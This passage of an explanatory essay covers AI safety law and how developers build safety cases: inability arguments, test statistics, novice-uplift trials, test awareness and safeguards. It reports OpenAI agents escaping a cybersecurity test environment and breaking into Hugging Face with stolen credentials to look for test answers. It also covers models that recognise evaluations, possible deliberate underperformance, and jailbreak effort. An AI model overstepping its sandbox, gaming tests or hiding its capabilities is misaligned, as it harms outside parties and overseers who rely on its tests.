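California's next attempt, SB 53, which Anthropic supported, became law in September 2025 and mainly requires disclosure. According to MultiState (2025), large developers must publish and file with the state an account of their testing and their precautions against catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. They must also follow the framework they publish. The law contains no general duty of reasonable care and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Late in the process, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm.

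New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53. Like SB 53, the enacted law is mainly a disclosure law, and it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

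The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring companies to show that their models are safe. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, including a safety margin, and goes ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must also justify that finding in a report to the EU's AI Office. The company therefore has to make the case for its model, as under California's original determination, but it can count its safeguards when arguing that the risk is acceptable and does not have to rule out a capability.

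In November 2026 California sued OpenAI under much older law. During a cybersecurity test that July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) had escaped an isolated testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, KQED reported. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). In its complaint, the state alleged that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets.

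*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. He alleges that the company developed and tested its models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. For example, according to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

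The claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, or interference with rights the public shares. The allegations concern care and honest disclosure. Bonta has to prove them, and neither claim requires OpenAI to prove that its models are safe. He seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

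SB 1047 might not have made Bonta's task much easier. Its ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk did not cover "training or reasonable evaluation", and the break-in happened during an evaluation. The duties to secure a model and to take reasonable care against critical harms would still have applied, but Bonta would have had to prove that OpenAI had breached them, and to connect a break-in that exposed five datasets to the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

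## What testing and safety cases can establish

Supporters of safety requirements also replied that, whatever the wording of SB 1047, a developer can show that a model is safe to a stated level of confidence without proving that nothing can go wrong. Engineers in other industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

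A safety case contains a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. "This model passed 500 tests" is only evidence. To turn that into a safety case, the developer has to state what the tests are meant to show and explain why a dangerous model would have failed them. The claim can be much narrower than the open-ended negative that critics had in mind. A developer might claim, for example, that over the next six months nobody without scientific training will be able to make a pathogen using its model through the company's own website.

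*Affirmative safety* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) was an early statement of this approach for AI. They proposed that regulators list categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each, and that developers be required to show that they kept the risk below it. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, which the final version of SB 1047 did not do. They suggested, as an illustration, a limit of 1 in 100,000 for a major threat to global security from AI-enabled biological weapons. They gave no time period, and a chance of 1 in 100,000 per year is very different from the same chance per model.

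They proposed that developers draw evidence from a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and from company practices such as information security. But they conceded that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case. In practice, developers have relied mostly on evidence from testing how models behave.

### The comparison with nuclear power

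Wasil and colleagues took nuclear regulation as one of their models. A reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years, but they need not prove that it is impossible. They could not establish that rate by observation, because a single reactor would have to run for about 30,000 years without core damage to support it with 95 percent confidence. Engineers instead estimate how often each pump, valve and power supply fails, then calculate which combinations of failures would damage the core and how often they would occur.

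The obvious objection is that engineers have decades of records on how pumps fail, but no comparable list of parts with known failure rates for a language model. A new model may also have abilities that its predecessors lacked. Language models have millions of users, some of whom are looking for ways to make them fail. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability.

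This is a strong reason to distrust precise numbers in an AI safety case, but a weaker reason to reject safety cases, because a developer can state its confidence in words and still show which step of the argument is least certain. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases after less than ten years of commercial operation.

A safety case can also mislead the people who write it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, soon after contractors had completed a safety case for the type. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. Some established practices help prevent this, such as assessing how much confidence each part of the argument deserves and updating the case from early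 development until the system is retired. Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise work on AI safety cases for departing from such methods.

### The steps of an inability argument

The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, which claims that the model cannot do the dangerous thing even when people try to make it. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) sketched one that divides the claim into capability limits and offers evidence that the model stays below each. They did not claim that such a case would be sufficient, even for near-future models. Goemans and colleagues' *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) offered a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks.

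Suppose a company wants to show that its model would not enable an amateur hacker to shut down a water utility. It starts by listing the routes an attack could take. On one route, the attacker finds a flaw in the utility's network, writes code to exploit it, moves from the office computers to the pump controls and avoids detection long enough to do damage. On another, the attacker tricks an employee into handing over a password. If the company overlooks a route, good test results on the others do not show that the model is safe.

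The company cannot attack a real utility, so it chooses test tasks to stand in for each stage, such as breaking into a practice network with planted flaws. These tasks should be somewhat easier than the real stages, because a model that fails an easier version would probably fail the real one too. Failure on a harder version would reveal little about whether the model could complete the real stage. The company can check its choice of tasks by giving them to people. If experienced attackers succeed and amateurs fail, the tasks probably measure the right skill.

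The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to bring out the most that the model can do. They turn off its refusals, give it hacking tools, let it try many times and perhaps fine-tune it on similar problems. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that leading developers' policies provide for evaluations designed to elicit a model's full capabilities. But Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argued that no team can get as much out of a model as the internet will after release, so developers have to allow for that gap when they set their thresholds.

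The threshold is the score at which the company would stop claiming that the model is incapable. The company should set it before testing, and set it low enough to allow for capabilities the testers failed to elicit. If the model stays below the threshold on at least one essential stage of every route, the company can conclude that an amateur could not complete the attack with the model's help. The conclusion fails if the amateur can get through that stage some other way, for instance by buying a stolen password.

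### How much a clean record shows

Statistics can put a number on part of this argument. Suppose testers run n independent trials, each with the same unknown probability p of a dangerous failure. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

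Three hundred clean trials therefore give an upper bound of 1 percent. A bound of one in a million takes about three million clean trials and would still allow an average of up to 1,000 failures per billion requests. The same formula gives the figure of 30,000 years for the reactor.

The trials must also be independent. If a tester writes 300 prompts by rewording the same ten scenarios, the results may provide little more evidence than ten trials. Ten trials without a failure leave an upper bound of about 26 percent on the failure rate.

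More seriously, the formula assumes that the trials are representative of later use. This may be roughly true of ordinary customers, but attackers search for prompts that work. Even an attacker who picked prompts at random would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success in three million attempts at a failure rate of one in a million, and software can make the attempts. Once attackers have a method that works, they can reuse and share it, so the average failure rate in testing no longer describes the risk.

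Testers can instead measure how much work a successful attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, times its own experts as they look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's announcement of the institute's December 2025 report. Every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. Several hours of expert work would deter a casual user, but probably not a determined group.

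### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The outcome of an inability argument can depend on the choice of test tasks, as two experiments published in February 2026 illustrate. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous exchanges) switched off.

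The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), and the difference was not statistically significant.

That interval is too wide for the result to prove that AI made no difference. The data are compatible with AI cutting novices' success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect an effect. At a success rate of 6.6 percent, researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling.

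Other measures suggested a modest benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models of the time made many mistakes, such as recommending the wrong DNA sequences and materials.

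To use such a trial in a safety case, a developer would have to decide in advance how large an effect it could tolerate, then show that the whole uncertainty interval lay below that limit. This trial could support a claim that AI did not triple novices' success at the core tasks, but it could not rule out a doubling. It also tested models from mid-2025, which newer models have since surpassed, on students who had eight weeks. A better-trained group with more time might have benefited more from AI, or less.

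The other experiment, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), tested novices on biology problems solvable at a computer. With AI, their accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, and their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). A developer relying on computer tasks would have had to give up an inability argument that it might have kept if it had relied on the laboratory trial. Laboratory trials are closer to the real danger but slow and expensive, so developers will usually have more evidence from computer tasks.

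### Models that recognise a test

Testing also assumes that a model behaves the same way during a test as it does afterwards. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. An alignment evaluation examines what a model chooses to do, such as whether it breaks rules to finish a task. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in such an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

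The model showed suspicion in 96 percent of cases, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret. Those results aren't necessarily wrong, because a model can suspect a test and still behave exactly as it otherwise would. Researchers could compare the cases in which the model showed suspicion with those in which it did not, but the second group would contain only 4 percent of cases.

Anthropic's investigators linked internal signs of test awareness to a specific choice the model made in 43 percent of the transcripts from the company's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objected that the company gave little or no estimate of how much test awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

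This problem affects inability arguments less, because a model that recognises a capability test would also have to underperform on purpose. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found that models could do this when told to, but as of its December 2025 report it had no evidence that they did it spontaneously.

### When the model has the capability

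An inability argument stops working once the model can do the dangerous thing, or once its developer can no longer tell whether it can. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave enough help with biological weapons to require its next level of safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards in place. The March 2024 text of SB 1047 would also have let a developer release a model with safeguards if it could not rule out a hazardous capability.

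By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company had made the same judgements about Mythos 5 in June, when that model's system card, *Claude Fable 5*, called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

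Anthropic now argues that its safeguards are good enough for CB-1, but for CB-2 it still relies on an inability argument, which depends heavily on judgement. In one exercise with Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, yet graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but asked what score would have met the threshold. He doubted that this method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

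The threshold has also changed, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. It previously concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, and now requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, but the new wording appears harder to meet, so a model could become more capable and still remain below the threshold.

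The inability argument has failed in cybersecurity for OpenAI's most capable models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met its "Critical" threshold. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* requires safeguards at that level even during development.

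The claim "our safeguards are sufficient" needs different evidence from "our model cannot do this". The developer must show that the safeguards cover everyone who can reach the model, that attackers cannot get around them without great effort, and that they stay on. Coverage can fail for mundane reasons. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in August that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and that it downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. The lapse does not mean that any contractor misused a model, but no test of the classifiers' accuracy would have revealed that they were off.

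Safeguards also change after release, often for good reasons. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said that Fable 5 would pass queries on some risky topics to a less capable model, and that this would sometimes affect harmless requests. Two months later, the company cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A safety case written for the launch would then have needed new evidence.

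Arguments that rely on safeguards are much less useful to a developer that publishes a model's weights, since anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. If such a model has a dangerous capability, the developer can argue little except that the capability adds nothing to what people can already do.

### Safety cases at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It described full safety cases as an aspiration. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases into the company's own process and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The company therefore starts arguing that a model is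 safe before the public has access, which matters when the danger can arise during testing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already has much of the structure of a safety case. Its section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, lists eight numbered claims and several limitations. In one claim, the company rates severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment as "very unlikely". In four supporting claims, about matters such as earlier models and its alignment tests, the company rates it as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

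Several moderately strong arguments can add up to a strong one only if they do not share a weakness. If models behave well mainly because they recognise tests, experience with earlier models and the results for the current one could both be misleading. One limitation Anthropic lists is that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

Anthropic also wrote in the August report that it had grown more uncertain after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Because of that uncertainty, it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low".
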